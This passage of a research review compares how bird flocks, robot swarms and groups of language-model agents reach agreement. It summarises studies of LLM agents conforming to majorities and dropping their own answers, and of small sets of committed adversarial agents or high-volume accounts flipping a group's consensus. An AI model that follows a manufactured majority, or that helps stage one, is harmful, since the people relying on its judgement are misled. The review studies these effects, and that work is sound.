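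With one or two neighbours, every network was disconnected and its robustness was zero. With five, almost all were connected. Robustness can't rise much above 1.4, its value when all members of the flock are linked to one another, so robustness per neighbour must eventually fall as the number of neighbours, $m$, grows. This ratio peaked at between five and nine neighbours in each flock, and its average over all flocks peaked at six or seven. Since most networks were already connected at five, the peak doesn't simply mark the point at which the flock becomes connected.

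The best number of neighbours depended on the flock's shape but not on how many birds it had. Young and colleagues measured thickness as the ratio of a flock's shortest to its longest dimension, which is 0 for a flat sheet and 1 for a ball. Their flocks ranged from 0.13 to 0.44. The best number was lower in thicker flocks, although thickness explained only 18% of the variation. The peak was higher in thicker flocks, and thickness explained 64% of the variation in its height. In artificial flocks of 1,200 randomly placed birds, the best number also fell with thickness at first and then levelled off. This fits the comparison of rings with random networks, because a flock that extends in more directions has fewer steps between its members.

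Strikingly, an estimate of how many neighbours birds follow and a calculation of how many would serve them well both give about seven, but they agree only on average. Across individual flocks, Young and colleagues found no correlation between the best number and the number inferred from the birds' positions. They did not find this surprising, since birds are unlikely to change how many neighbours they follow whenever the flock changes shape. The estimate from flight directions, about 21, is also well outside the range of 1 to 11 neighbours that they tested.

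The result also depends heavily on dividing by $m$, which can favour a small number of neighbours even when it performs poorly. On the ring of 100 agents, the same ratio is 0.17 with two neighbours and 0.12 with six, although the variance is four times as high with two. If following more birds takes a starling little extra effort until it reaches ten, it should follow more than seven. Young and colleagues also tried dividing the speed of consensus by $m$, and that ratio had no peak at small numbers of neighbours. Seven is therefore a good compromise between effort and steadiness in a calm flock, if each neighbour takes the same effort to follow.

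### How a change reaches the whole flock

A bird with seven neighbours can still affect birds on the far side of a flock of thousands. Cavagna, Cimarelli and colleagues (2009), in *Scale-free correlations in bird flocks*, tracked the velocities of starlings in 24 flocks, with 122 to 4,268 birds. The birds flew in nearly the same direction, averaging 0.96 on Vicsek's scale of 0 to 1. The team subtracted the flock's average velocity from each bird's own velocity $\mathbf{v}_i$, which left the bird's deviation:

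$$\mathbf{u}_i = \mathbf{v}_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{v}_k$$

They then averaged the product $\mathbf{u}_i \cdot \mathbf{u}_j$ over all pairs of birds at a given distance. A positive average means birds that far apart tend to deviate in the same way. The distance at which the average falls to zero is the *correlation length*, which is roughly the size of the regions where birds deviate together.

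The correlation length was about 35% of the flock's length, whether the flock was 9 metres long or 86. Differences in speed followed the same pattern, at 36%. Such correlations are *scale-free*, meaning that their length is proportional to the size of the group. If birds influenced one another only over a fixed distance, the correlated regions would be the same size in every flock.

The correlation must reach zero at some distance in any flock, because the deviations add up to zero and so some birds must deviate one way and others the opposite way. The evidence is that this distance grows with the size of the flock. When Cavagna and colleagues replaced the real deviations with artificial ones that were correlated only over a short fixed length, the regions no longer grew with the flock.

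They compare the process to the game of telephone, in which each player whispers only to the next, but a phrase can travel a long way if everyone repeats it accurately. How far it gets depends on the noise at each step as well as the number of links. A flock that followed a leader would be just as well aligned, but a turn by any other bird would have little effect on the rest, and the flock would miss any danger the leader failed to see. High alignment is therefore poor evidence that a group can react. *Optimal Network Topology for Responsive Collective Behavior* (Mateo, Horsevad and colleagues, 2018) points out that swarms of midges are poorly aligned but have strong correlations.

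Physicists disagree about what produces the correlations in direction and speed among starlings. Low noise might be enough to explain the correlations in direction, because a group that has settled on one of many equally good directions can easily change course. Speed is harder for a bird to change, so Cavagna and colleagues suspected that flocks are near a *critical point*, a level of noise on the border between order and disorder where small changes have the largest effects. *Colloquium* (2017), a review of criticality in living systems, also distinguishes direction from speed in this way. But *Marginal speed confinement resolves the conflict between correlation and control* (2021) argues that real flocks are too well ordered to be near an ordinary critical point, and attributes the speed correlations to how birds control their own speed.

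The correlations show how far an influence reaches but not how quickly. Other experiments covered in *Colloquium* measured this speed directly and found that turns spread very fast. In a group that passes changes on this faithfully, limiting each member to a few neighbours does not keep a change local, even if it began with a false alarm.

### Fast and slow signals

More links help a group follow slow changes but hinder it with fast ones, and Mateo and colleagues worked out the best number of neighbours for each speed. The leader, the agent that swings back and forth, does so at frequency $\omega$, and the others average over their neighbours without knowing which agent it is. Frequency is relative to the agents' own speed of adjustment, so at $\omega = 0.1$ one full swing takes about 63 times as long as an agent's typical reaction. The measure of success is, roughly, the number of agents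 that manage to follow. For 2,048 agents on a ring, the best number was:

| Frequency of the leader's swing | Best number of neighbours |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.002 | Everyone |
| 0.01 | About 20 |
| 0.1 | About 6 |
| Above 0.28 | 2 |

The two middle values come from a formula fitted to the results, $k^* = 1.56\,\omega^{-0.56}$. When the signal is ten times as fast, each member should attend to between a quarter and a third as many neighbours. Group size made no visible difference over this range, so a larger swarm does not need more links per member to follow the same signal.

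Other networks had different formulas. When agents formed tight cliques with single links between them, the best number of neighbours fell in proportion to $1/\omega$. On a two-dimensional grid or a random network, the best number jumped from everyone to the smallest possible number at a certain frequency, so six or seven was never best.

For groups of eleven agents, a computer search looked for the network of any shape that responded best to a leader's signal, averaged over which agent led. For slow signals, the best network linked every agent to every other. At a signal frequency of $\omega = 0.2$, it was a clique of seven with the others around the edge, and at 0.4 and above it was separate clusters of four, three or two. Small clusters follow a fast leader well because no agents outside the cluster hold them back, but a flock connected this way would break up.

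The robots showed the same trade-off, although ten followers were too few for an intermediate number of neighbours to work best. With two neighbours per robot, the four or five robots closest to the leader followed it reasonably well, whether it rotated at 0.04 or 0.06 turns per second, but the rest lagged behind. With every robot linked to every other, the whole swarm followed closely up to about 0.05 turns per second, but its response collapsed at higher speeds.

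Fast signals also arise when the informed members keep changing. *Effect of Correlations in Swarms on Collective Response* describes how ants carrying food to their nest rely on nestmates that have recently joined and know the way. These newcomers lose track of the direction after a while and others take over, so the group has to agree on a direction while still responding to new guides.

How agents adjust to their neighbours matters too. *Adaptive leadership overcomes persistence–responsivity trade-off in flocking* simulated flocks in which a single bird was forced to turn. When birds averaged their neighbours' headings, the flock responded weakly however many neighbours each bird had. The turn spread slowly when they had few and was averaged out when they had many. Under another rule, a turning bird passes its turn on through a quantity called spin. The response then depended mainly on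 how strongly the birds were coupled, and much less on how many neighbours they had.

### The same number of links in different arrangements

Two groups can have the same number of links per agent and still respond differently. *Transition from simple to complex contagion in collective decision-making* (Horsevad, Mateo and colleagues, 2022) explains this with a distinction from research on social networks. In a *simple contagion*, one contact is enough to pass on a behaviour, as with many diseases. In a *complex contagion*, an agent needs to encounter the behaviour from two or more sources before adopting it, as people may with an unfamiliar technology.

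Simple contagions spread best through shortcuts, which bring distant agents within a few steps of each other. Complex contagions do better in networks with high *clustering*, where an agent's neighbours are also neighbours of each other, because a cluster gives an agent several sources at once instead of the single source a shortcut provides.

Horsevad and colleagues first reproduced this in a standard model with 10,000 agents and an average of 16 links per agent. In this model, an agent adopts a behaviour once a set share of its neighbours has. The behaviour spread faster in networks with shortcuts when the required share was below 10%, and faster in clustered networks when it was above 28%.

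A further test used agents that had no threshold and only averaged, with a leader that swung back and forth. The same reversal appeared as the swings got faster. For slow swings, the best networks had a low *Kirchhoff index*, $N\sum 1/\lambda_i$, which is essentially the same sum that determines disagreement under noise. Networks that limit this disagreement therefore also follow slow changes well. For fast swings, clustering mattered instead.

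Horsevad and colleagues ran a physical test with nine robots and a leader, linked as a random network, a ring or a set of cliques, with an average of four links per robot. When the leader made up to 0.06 turns per second, the three networks performed alike. Between 0.06 and 0.2, the cliques followed the leader best, then the ring, then the random network. This is probably because robots in a clique with the leader turn at about the same time and then reinforce one another. In a random network, most of a follower's other neighbours have not yet turned, and their old headings cancel out much of the change.

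Horsevad and colleagues call a contagion simple or complex according to which kind of network helps the signal spread, and no robot in their experiment strictly needed two sources before it moved. With only ten robots, the three networks had path lengths too similar to show the advantage of shortcuts for slow signals. Even so, the experiment shows that the number of neighbours is not enough to describe a network, because random links worked better against noise and local clusters worked better for a fast signal.

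### When a minority finds something better

Unlike headings, places can't be averaged, so a swarm choosing between them has to pick one. In *When less is more*, Talamali, Saha and colleagues (2021) had 50 small robots called Kilobots agree on the best of up to three sites in an arena one metre square. The sites were virtual, so an overhead system signalled to each robot when it was near one and how good that site was, on a scale from 0 to 1, with random errors of about 0.1.

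Each robot remembered one site and its own estimate of that site's quality, and followed these rules:

1. Every half second, it broadcast the site's location with a probability equal to its estimate, so robots that favoured better sites sent more votes.
2. Every two seconds, it picked one of the messages it had received at random.
3. If the message named a different site, the robot stopped broadcasting and set off to inspect that site. It kept reading messages on the way, and these could send it elsewhere.
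4. On arrival, it made its own estimate and started broadcasting again.

A robot that found a better site by chance could also switch to it. Messages contained only a site's location, not an estimate of its quality, so one robot's misjudgement did not pass to the next. Copying a randomly chosen neighbour is called the *voter model*, and the silent period after a conflicting message is called *cross-inhibition*.

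In an experiment by Talamali and colleagues, all the robots started out committed to a site of quality 0.6, and then a site of quality 0.8 appeared. A run counted as a success if, on average, more than 80% of the robots favoured the new site over the last ten minutes. When messages reached only 10 centimetres, the swarm succeeded in all six runs with real robots and all 100 simulations. When every message reached the whole swarm, the swarm did not adapt reliably. In a simpler simulation, with sites of quality 0.7 and 0.8, fully linked groups of more than ten never adapted.

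Talamali and colleagues explain this by competition between messages. A robot with $m$ neighbours reads one message at a time, so the chance that it reads any given neighbour's message is only about $1/m$. If 50 robots are spread evenly over the arena, each has about 1.5 others within 10 centimetres, compared with 49 when messages reach everyone.

The robots' low speed makes this worse. A Kilobot moves about a centimetre a second, so one that sets off for a new site 20 centimetres away reads around ten messages before it arrives. With global communication, nearly all of these name the old site, and the robot turns back. With short-range communication, it hears only from nearby robots, some of which may have found the new site themselves, and sometimes it receives no messages. A few robots near the new site can then form a local majority and win over others a few at a time.

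Too short a range also slowed the swarm, because robots seldom met. An intermediate range gave the best combination of speed and reliability. The robots didn't all have to be connected at any one moment, because they moved around. The swarm needed a larger improvement to leave a good site than to leave a poor one, although no robot had a rule requiring this.

The University of Sheffield said in a press release, *Less chat can help robots make better decisions*, that the study disproved the theory that more connections always make information exchange more effective. That is fair only if "always" is taken literally. In Talamali and colleagues' tests, information spread fastest when all the agents were linked, as long as no voting was needed. Robots with perfect sensors could do well without communicating at all. A short communication range helps when noisy agents vote and only a few of them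 have the new information.

These results may not depend much on the voting rule. A mathematical model predicted the same failure for robots that switch sites immediately, without the silent period. Simulated robots that followed the majority of their neighbours also benefited from fewer links. The real robots used only cross-inhibition, so the evidence for other rules comes from models and simulations.

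Software agents that each read a few random posts from a shared board face much the same problem as robots with global range, since a lone discovery has to compete with everything else on the board. But a Kilobot can send only a location, while a software agent can explain why the new option is better and include evidence, so a single post might be more persuasive than a single robot's vote.

A foraging experiment appears to contradict Talamali and colleagues. In *Adaptive Foraging in Dynamic Environments Using Scale-Free Interaction Networks*, robots resting in a nest exchanged information about how much food they had found. When the food supply changed, the swarm responded faster if some robots were hubs than if each robot communicated only with those nearby. The two findings are compatible if the benefit of wider communication depends on how many robots notice the change. Many foragers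 notice a shift in the food supply, so their reports support one another and hubs only spread them faster. In contrast, very few robots know about a new site at first, and their messages compete with everyone else's.

### Why seven is not a universal constant

The best number of neighbours therefore depends on the noise, the speed of the change and the rule for adjusting to others. Young and colleagues calculated that about seven is best for starlings in calm flight. For agents on a ring following a leader's signal, the best number can be anything from two to everyone. Talamali and colleagues' Kilobots did well with an average of about 1.5.

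Six neighbours also stood out in simulations by Giardini, Hardy and daCunha (2026). In *Evolved Collectives Combine Complex Internal Representations with Simple Outputs*, they evolved small neural networks to steer simulated agents and ran 3,024 combinations of settings. The groups produced the widest variety of collective patterns when each agent attended to six neighbours. Giardini and colleagues call the match with birds suggestive, and the evidence is no stronger than that, because they tried only two, four, six and eight neighbours, and variety of patterns is not the same as staying together or responding quickly.

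A short communication range does not suit every task either. In *Towards Decentralized Formation of Minimum-Length Communication Networks Using Robot Swarms* (2026), some robots must visit separate targets while others act as relays to keep the swarm connected. For every number of targets tested, fewer robots had to serve as relays when they could communicate over longer distances. The method also ran on 16 real robots, with five visiting targets and eleven available to connect them. A long range helped in this task because it let the robots cover more ground with fewer links, whereas in Talamali and colleagues' arena it gave every robot 49 competing sources.

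A count of links also doesn't show which members listen without sending. *Stabilizing Role of Uninformed Participants in Collective Decision Making* (2026) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 100 Kilobots chose between two identical sites and some did not signal a preference. The swarm stayed undecided for a long time before it settled, and its behaviour then varied much less. The paper concludes that members without a preference first delay a decision and then stabilise it. Since the two sites were equally good, the data can't show whether the delay would lead to better choices.

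If the best number of neighbours changes with the situation, agents could adjust it. Mateo and colleagues recommend rewiring a swarm to match the speed of the signals it has to follow. Talamali and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a way for each robot to do this without central control. A robot that has just gathered new information would reduce its communication range so that the majority could not immediately override it, and a robot with old information would increase its range to catch up with the others. Each robot would have to judge how fresh its own information was, which is simpler than judging whether the information was right.

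## How a language-model agent responds to its neighbours

Talamali and colleagues wrote the rule that each Kilobot followed, but nobody writes such a rule for a language model. An agent receives a description of what others have done, and its reply depends on the model, the topic and the wording. To predict what a group will do, researchers first have to measure the *response function*, which is the probability that an agent adopts a behaviour given what its neighbours do. This is easier than inferring a starling's rule from photographs, because researchers can put the same model in the same situation hundreds of times and count the answers.

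A more literal way to compare models with birds is to let a model steer a boid. Rahman, Schranz and Hayat (2025) tried this with three boids in *LLM-Powered Swarms*. At each step, each boid sent the model three prompts, one for each of Reynolds's rules, with the other boids' positions and velocities as text. It then moved according to the numbers in the replies. Over 30 trials of five steps each, ordinary code was better than the model at keeping the boids together without crowding. The model's results also varied more, and it took about 300 times as long.

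This test was too small to settle much. Each boid had only two possible neighbours, so selecting them by a fixed count or by a fixed distance could hardly produce different networks, and five steps are too few for a flock to form, split and re-form. The prompts also spelled out the rule, for instance by telling a boid to move slightly towards the average position of those within a given radius. The test therefore measured how well a model does vector arithmetic, not how it uses information about its neighbours without being told how.

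### Following the majority

*AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2025) measures how ten models respond to a majority when there is no other reason to prefer either option. It was published in *Science Advances* in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. Each agent supports one of two options with meaningless names, such as *k* and *z*, and the group starts evenly divided. At each step, the program picks an agent at random, shows it a list of all the others under random names with the option each one supports, and asks which option it wants to support. The prompt contains no instruction to agree with anyone and omits the agent's own current choice. The agents have no memory. The population is *well-mixed*, meaning that any agent can interact with any other.

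The names of the options affect which one a model chooses. Models preferred "Yes" to "No" so strongly that the preference distorted the results. When the options were letters, the preference was weak, and De Marzo and colleagues cancelled it out by swapping the two names at random.

In groups of 50, agents running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, after an average of ten or fewer updates per agent, while agents running Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never reached it.

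One formula fitted nearly all the models. Let $m$ be the number of agents supporting the first option minus the number supporting the second, divided by the size of the group. It is 0 for an even split and 1 or −1 for full agreement. The probability that an agent picks the first option is then:

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right]$$

This curve is S-shaped, and $\beta$, which De Marzo and colleagues call the *majority force*, sets its steepness. When $\beta$ is zero, the agent ignores the others and picks either option with equal probability. When $\beta$ is very high, it joins even the slimmest majority. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo leaned somewhat against small majorities, so the AlphaGalileo press release *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* slightly oversimplifies when it reports that all ten models tended to follow the majority.

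Whether a majority grows depends on whether $\beta$ is above or below 1. Suppose that 60% of the agents support the first option, so $m$ is 0.2. With a majority force of 1.5, the next agent picks that option with a probability of 65%, which is more than its current share, so the majority tends to grow. With a force of 0.9, the probability is 59% and the majority tends to shrink. The group settles where the two match:

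$$m = \tanh(\beta m)$$

An even split, $m = 0$, always solves this equation. With $\beta = 1.5$ there is also a solution at $m \approx 0.86$, because $\tanh(1.5 \times 0.86) \approx 0.86$, and a mirror image at −0.86. The even split is then unstable, and the group ends up with about 93% of its members on one side. With $\beta = 0.9$, the even split is the only solution. Two groups that both start at 55% to 45% would develop as follows if all agents reconsidered at once and chance played no part:

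| Round | Share of the larger side, majority force 1.5 | Majority force 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 57% | 54% |
| 3 | 66% | 54% |
| 5 | 79% | 53% |
| 10 | 93% | 52% |
| Limit | 93% | 50% |

Order appears when the majority force rises above a critical value, whereas in Vicsek's model it appears when the noise level falls below one. In the voter model, which lies close to the boundary, an agent copies a random neighbour. It therefore picks each option with a probability equal to that option's share, so a majority has no tendency to grow or shrink. Language models with a majority force above 1 amplify the majority among their neighbours.

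### Why large groups stop agreeing

A group that is 93% on one side still hasn't reached consensus. With a majority force of 1.5, an agent that sees all the others agreeing picks the other option about 5% of the time. A group of ten will often be unanimous by luck, but a group of 1,000 will practically never be. When nearly everyone agrees, the expected number of dissenters is about $N e^{-2\beta}$, which falls below one when

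$$\beta > \tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$$

De Marzo and colleagues found this second threshold by a more careful calculation. It is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Above it, the time a group needs to agree grows only logarithmically with its size. Below it, the time grows exponentially, so a large group practically never reaches full agreement.

For most models the majority force also weakened as the list of agents got longer. The models could still count the names reliably, so this was not simply a failure to find the majority. A weakening force and a rising threshold must eventually cross, and De Marzo and colleagues took the crossing point as the largest group that can agree:

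| Model | Largest group that can agree |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 |
| GPT-4o | About 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 1,000, the largest size tested |

Groups could also split. If a group failed to agree in the time allowed, its two sides separated and each started again. A group of 150 agents running Llama 3 70B split repeatedly until the resulting groups were small enough to agree. One of these, with 25 members, agreed quickly.

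The estimates for large groups rest on few runs, including a single run of GPT-4 Turbo with 1,000 agents. De Marzo and colleagues compare these group sizes with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 150 to 200 relationships, but agreeing on a letter is much easier than maintaining a relationship. In ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, De Marzo says the results show that "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can work together on complex tasks.

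### Groups that stay where they were pushed

Agents seldom choose between meaningless letters. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with nine mostly newer models and 100 pairs of real positions, from renewable energy against fossil fuels to pizza against pasta. The response kept its shape but shifted sideways:

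$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\{\tanh[\beta(m + h)] + 1\right\}$$

Here $h$ is the model's bias. An agent with a bias of 0.2 behaves as if support for the first option were ten percentage points higher than it is.

When the bias is weak enough, a group's starting opinions can determine its final one. De Marzo and colleagues ran groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents that had to choose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly divided always settled on the first. When 70% of agents started on the second, some groups settled on the first and some on the second. When 90% did, virtually all the groups stayed with the second. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, every group ended up supporting renewable energy, regardless of how it started.

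A consensus against the bias can last only if the majority force is above 1 and the bias is smaller than a limit:

$$|h| < \sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}} - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\text{artanh}\sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}}$$

The limit is 0.14 for a majority force of 1.5 and 0.43 for a force of 3, so a group with stronger conformity can hold a position despite a stronger bias against it among its members. More than 60% of the pairs met the condition with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a small Gemini 2.5 model and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. When De Marzo and colleagues started groups with 95% of the agents on the disfavoured side, the formula correctly identified the pairs for which the agents stayed there and those for which they returned to the favoured side.

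The paper calls these lasting states "misaligned", but this means only that the group holds the opposite of what it would have chosen from an even start. The term is stronger than the evidence supports, since many of the pairs concern contested political questions and some are matters of taste.

They then tried to change a group's position using *committed agents*, which never change their own. When they added 35 committed supporters of "biological sex classification" to 50 ordinary agents, the ordinary agents changed sides and did not change back after the supporters were removed. In a similar test with renewable energy, the 50 ordinary agents returned to their original position once the committed opponents were removed, even when there had been 225 of them.

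This dependence on the past is called *hysteresis*. De Marzo and colleagues measured it by starting with 30 committed agents on one side, gradually reducing them to none, building up to 30 on the other side, and then reversing the process. The group switched opinion at a different point on the way back. Between the two points, it could hold either opinion, depending on which side's committed agents it had met earlier. The individual agents had no memory, so the only record of the past was the list of current opinions in each prompt.

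The same theory predicts the *critical mass*, the smallest fraction of committed agents that can overturn an established consensus. For agents with no bias, it is about 9% of the enlarged group when the majority force is 1.5, and about 24% when the force is 3. Strong conformity therefore makes a group harder to flip, but also less likely to recover if it does flip. Across the models and opinion pairs, the observed tipping points varied around the predicted ones, but their averages followed the predictions closely.

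De Marzo and colleagues warn that "small numbers" of adversarial agents can do this, and report cases where fewer than 10% were enough. But the 35 agents in their main example made up 41% of the group after they were added. An attacker might need fewer accounts in practice, because an agent responds to the opinions it sees, and a few accounts that post constantly can look like a majority.

The new experiments also cast doubt on the limits to group size. In groups of 20 to 500 agents running Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B or GPT-5 mini, the majority force stayed about the same or rose slightly as the group grew, while the bias shrank. In the first study, the majority force had weakened for most models. The cause of the difference is unclear because the two studies used different models, options and prompts. The figure of 30 or 80 agents is best read as a measurement of one older model in one task.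 Even a constant force would not guarantee unanimity in larger groups, because the threshold rises with group size.

Both experiments make conformity easy, because the prompt contains little besides the other agents' choices, and an agent can't see what it chose last time or why. In the second study, De Marzo and colleagues also turned off or minimised the models' reasoning where they could. Five different wordings of the prompt gave the same S-shaped response, but some shifted it enough to move an opinion pair across the limit. Dolan (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* that De Marzo expects goals or rewards to make coordination easier. That may be true when all the agents have the same goal, but neither experiment tested it.

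### Current models and unanimous groups

Newer models conform too, at least when the majority's answer is plausible. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They adapted Solomon Asch's 1950s experiment, in which people judged the length of a line after hearing others give the same wrong answer.

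Rajasekaran and Vasileiou first asked each model 100 times to fill the blank in a sentence, to measure how often it chose each word. They then offered it pairs of words, along with two fillers, and told it that up to ten other participants had all chosen the word it had chosen less often. If the model sometimes chose that word on its own, hearing that one participant had chosen it raised its share by 22 percentage points, and hearing that ten had raised it by 49. Nearly all the increase came with the first five participants.

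Closeness in meaning mattered more than the size of the group. With ten participants, a word the model had never used gained 30 points if it was close in meaning to the model's favourite, and nothing if it was far. When the word was one the models sometimes used, the shift ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These results come from ten sentences, most of which had several acceptable answers, so they are better evidence that models conform when the choice is close than that they abandon a clearly correct answer. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a few agents could still move a model a long way through a series of small, plausible steps, but they did not test this.

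Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, found a similar pattern for beliefs. An agent's probability of adopting a claim rose along an S-shaped curve as more peers endorsed it. The number of peers needed depended on the claim's plausibility, its source's reliability and the agent's disposition. Claims spread further on clustered networks than on random ones, as complex contagions do. A consensus was far harder to remove than to establish, so hysteresis can also occur in groups where agents don't all see one another.

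### Two of ten, or twenty of a hundred

The participants in Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's test always agreed with one another, so 100% of them supported the suggested word whether there was one or five. Five participants still had more effect than one, so the model was not responding only to the fraction supporting the word.

Most theories of how behaviour spreads assume that an agent responds either to the fraction of its neighbours who have adopted a behaviour or to the number who have. A model that Duncan Watts published in 2002 sets each agent's threshold as a fraction. At a threshold of 20%, an agent with five neighbours needs one of them to adopt, but an agent with 50 needs ten. A count rule would require the same number for both agents. Experiments in which everyone has the same number of neighbours cannot show which rule people or agents follow. *What shifts threshold distributions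 in social contagions?* (2025) acknowledges this problem in an experiment where each participant had four neighbours, so two neighbours were always half of them.

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, varied both numbers. They told agents running Mistral 7B, a small open model, to act as social media users trying to maximise engagement. Each agent saw a short political post and learned that $m$ of the $k$ accounts it followed supported it. It then answered yes or no to sharing the post. The response function is therefore:

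$$f(m,k) = P(\text{share} \mid m \text{ of } k \text{ followed accounts have shared})$$

They measured this for 147 values of $k$ between 1 and 155, with 200 queries for each combination of $m$ and $k$. That took about two million queries for each of four posts.

When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The fraction at which sharing became more likely than not fell as the number of contacts rose:

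| Contacts | Fraction that must have shared | Number that must have shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 28–34% | About 6 or 7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | 9 to 15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | 12 to 18 |

If agents responded only to the fraction of their contacts who shared, the second column would stay constant and an agent with 152 contacts would need about 47 sharers, whereas if they responded only to the number of sharers, the third column would stay constant. The agents fell between the two, and the number of sharers needed grew very roughly as the square root of the number of contacts. For agents with many contacts, the curves also had small dips, where one more sharer made an agent slightly less likely to share.

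A post's content affected sharing most among agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared "Everybody should have the right to own a gun", the agent shared it 82% of the time, compared with 2% for "Migration must be stopped". Agents with many contacts shared the four posts at much more similar rates.

People may respond differently. Baumann and Starnini cite one study in which the fraction of contacts that Skype users needed did not seem to depend on how many contacts they had. Other researchers found that well-connected Twitter users were less likely to share a given message, because more messages competed for their attention. Mistral 7B received the count in a ready-made sentence, so it had no competing messages to read.

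### Cascades among 1,000 agents

Baumann and Starnini then simulated whole networks, with a language-model call for every decision. They gave the post to a few randomly chosen agents, which shared it, and let the cascade run until no one else did. An agent that declined got another chance whenever one more of its contacts shared. These chances add up. An agent with only a 10% probability of sharing at each of five exposures has a 41% probability of sharing by the end. In general, the probability that it has shared by the time $m$ contacts have is:

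$$F(m,k) = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m}\left[1 - f(j,k)\right]$$

This formula treats each decision as independent, which is correct here because the agents did not remember having declined.

Each network had 1,000 agents. Two had random links, averaging two or five per agent. In the third, each new agent linked to three existing ones, with a preference for those that already had many links, which produced hubs and an average of nearly six links per agent. From the measured responses, Baumann and Starnini calculated what share of the agents had to start with the post for it to reach half the group:

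| Post | Random, two links | Random, five links | With hubs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Migration must be limited." | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| "Migration must be stopped." | Over 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| "The police should be defunded." | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| "Everybody should have the right to own a gun." | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

The full simulations closely matched these calculations, although the post about the police spread slightly more easily than predicted. The close match is unsurprising because the agents' only inputs were the post, $m$ and $k$.

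Three of the posts spread more easily when the network had more links, and more easily still when it had hubs. Hubs probably help because a smaller fraction of their contacts is enough to persuade them, and because they then reach many others. Starting a post at hubs instead of at random should make it spread even more easily.

The gun post spread most easily on the sparsest network. In Watts's theory, a cascade can grow from almost nothing if each new sharer can, on its own, get an average of more than one other agent to share. On the sparsest network, that average was 0.79 for the gun post, close to the threshold of one, and between 0.03 and 0.33 for the other posts. An agent with more contacts gives less weight to a single sharer, so extra links made it harder for the post to start spreading.

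### The cost of ignoring degree

Measuring one response curve takes much less work than measuring 147, and De Marzo and colleagues successfully predicted the behaviour of their groups from a single curve for each model, topic and group size. A single curve works when every agent sees the same number of others. Baumann and Starnini tested whether one would also work on networks by averaging their curves over all the degrees in the network and giving every agent the averaged curve.

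On the network with hubs, the averaged curve predicted that every post would take off from at most 1% of the agents, but the posts actually needed between 4% and 13%. The average gave equal weight to each degree (number of contacts) that occurred in the network. Only 11% of the agents had ten or more contacts, but they accounted for 94% of the different degrees, so the curve represented every agent almost as a hub. Weighting each degree by the number of agents that had it reduced the average error in a cascade's predicted final size from 14 to 9 percentage points.

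A curve measured only on agents with 155 contacts did even worse. When Baumann and Starnini applied it using the fraction of contacts who had shared a post, every post spread immediately, because one sharer among three contacts is already a large fraction. When they used the number of sharers instead, almost nothing spread, because an agent with three contacts can never see a dozen sharers.

The averaged curve usually predicted too much spreading, but for the gun post on the sparsest network it predicted too little, by up to half the population. Because the error went in both directions, no simple correction was available. The error was zero when all agents had the same number of contacts and grew as those numbers became more unequal.

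These results come from one model with 7 billion parameters, one prompt and four posts. A larger model, or an agent that remembers what it has already rejected, might respond differently. The agents also saw only the number of supporters, not their identities or reasons.

El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, studied around 10,000 groups, mostly of 32 agents, in which each agent sent its neighbours an opinion and a short argument over eight rounds. The agents' prompts labelled some neighbours as friendly and others as unfriendly. The researchers fitted an S-shaped response to the sum of the neighbours' influences. This predicted an agent's next opinion with 75% to 86% accuracy on a measure where guessing scores 50%, while a rule based on the average opinion of the whole group scored 55% to 74%. Some of that advantage must come from knowing which neighbours were unfriendly,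 as agents may give such a neighbour less weight or even move away from its opinion. The approach also worked for a group of 64 agents that combined GPT-5.6 Sol with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

On mathematics problems, neighbours with the correct answer had more influence than those with the wrong one. Groups moved from a wrong majority to the right answer more often than the reverse. When agents can explain their answers, the quality of the explanations therefore matters as well as the number of supporters.

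### What carries over from flocks

Some findings about flocks concern only which links exist. For example, when each bird responds to a fixed number of neighbours, a closed group can end up cut off from the rest. These findings should hold for language models too, whatever their response function.

Findings about how fast a group agrees, or how many neighbours are best, usually depend on agents averaging their neighbours' behaviour. With equal weights, an average depends on the fraction of neighbours doing something, not on the number of neighbours. The best numbers of neighbours that Mateo and colleagues found, for example, depend on such averaging. Baumann and Starnini's agents gave the same fraction much more weight when it represented more contacts, so those numbers cannot be assumed to apply to these agents.

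Suppose a software agent reads every message above a similarity cut-off. It reads 10 messages on a quiet day and 100 on a busy one, and 20% of them support a claim on both days. An agent that averages would behave the same way each day, but one that responded like Mistral 7B would almost never pass the claim on during the quiet day and would often do so on the busy one. Crowding would therefore help the claim spread through the group, even if the share of agents who believed it stayed the same. A discovery made by a single agent would still have difficulty spreading, as it did among the Kilobots, because a lone supporter loses influence as the number of contacts grows.

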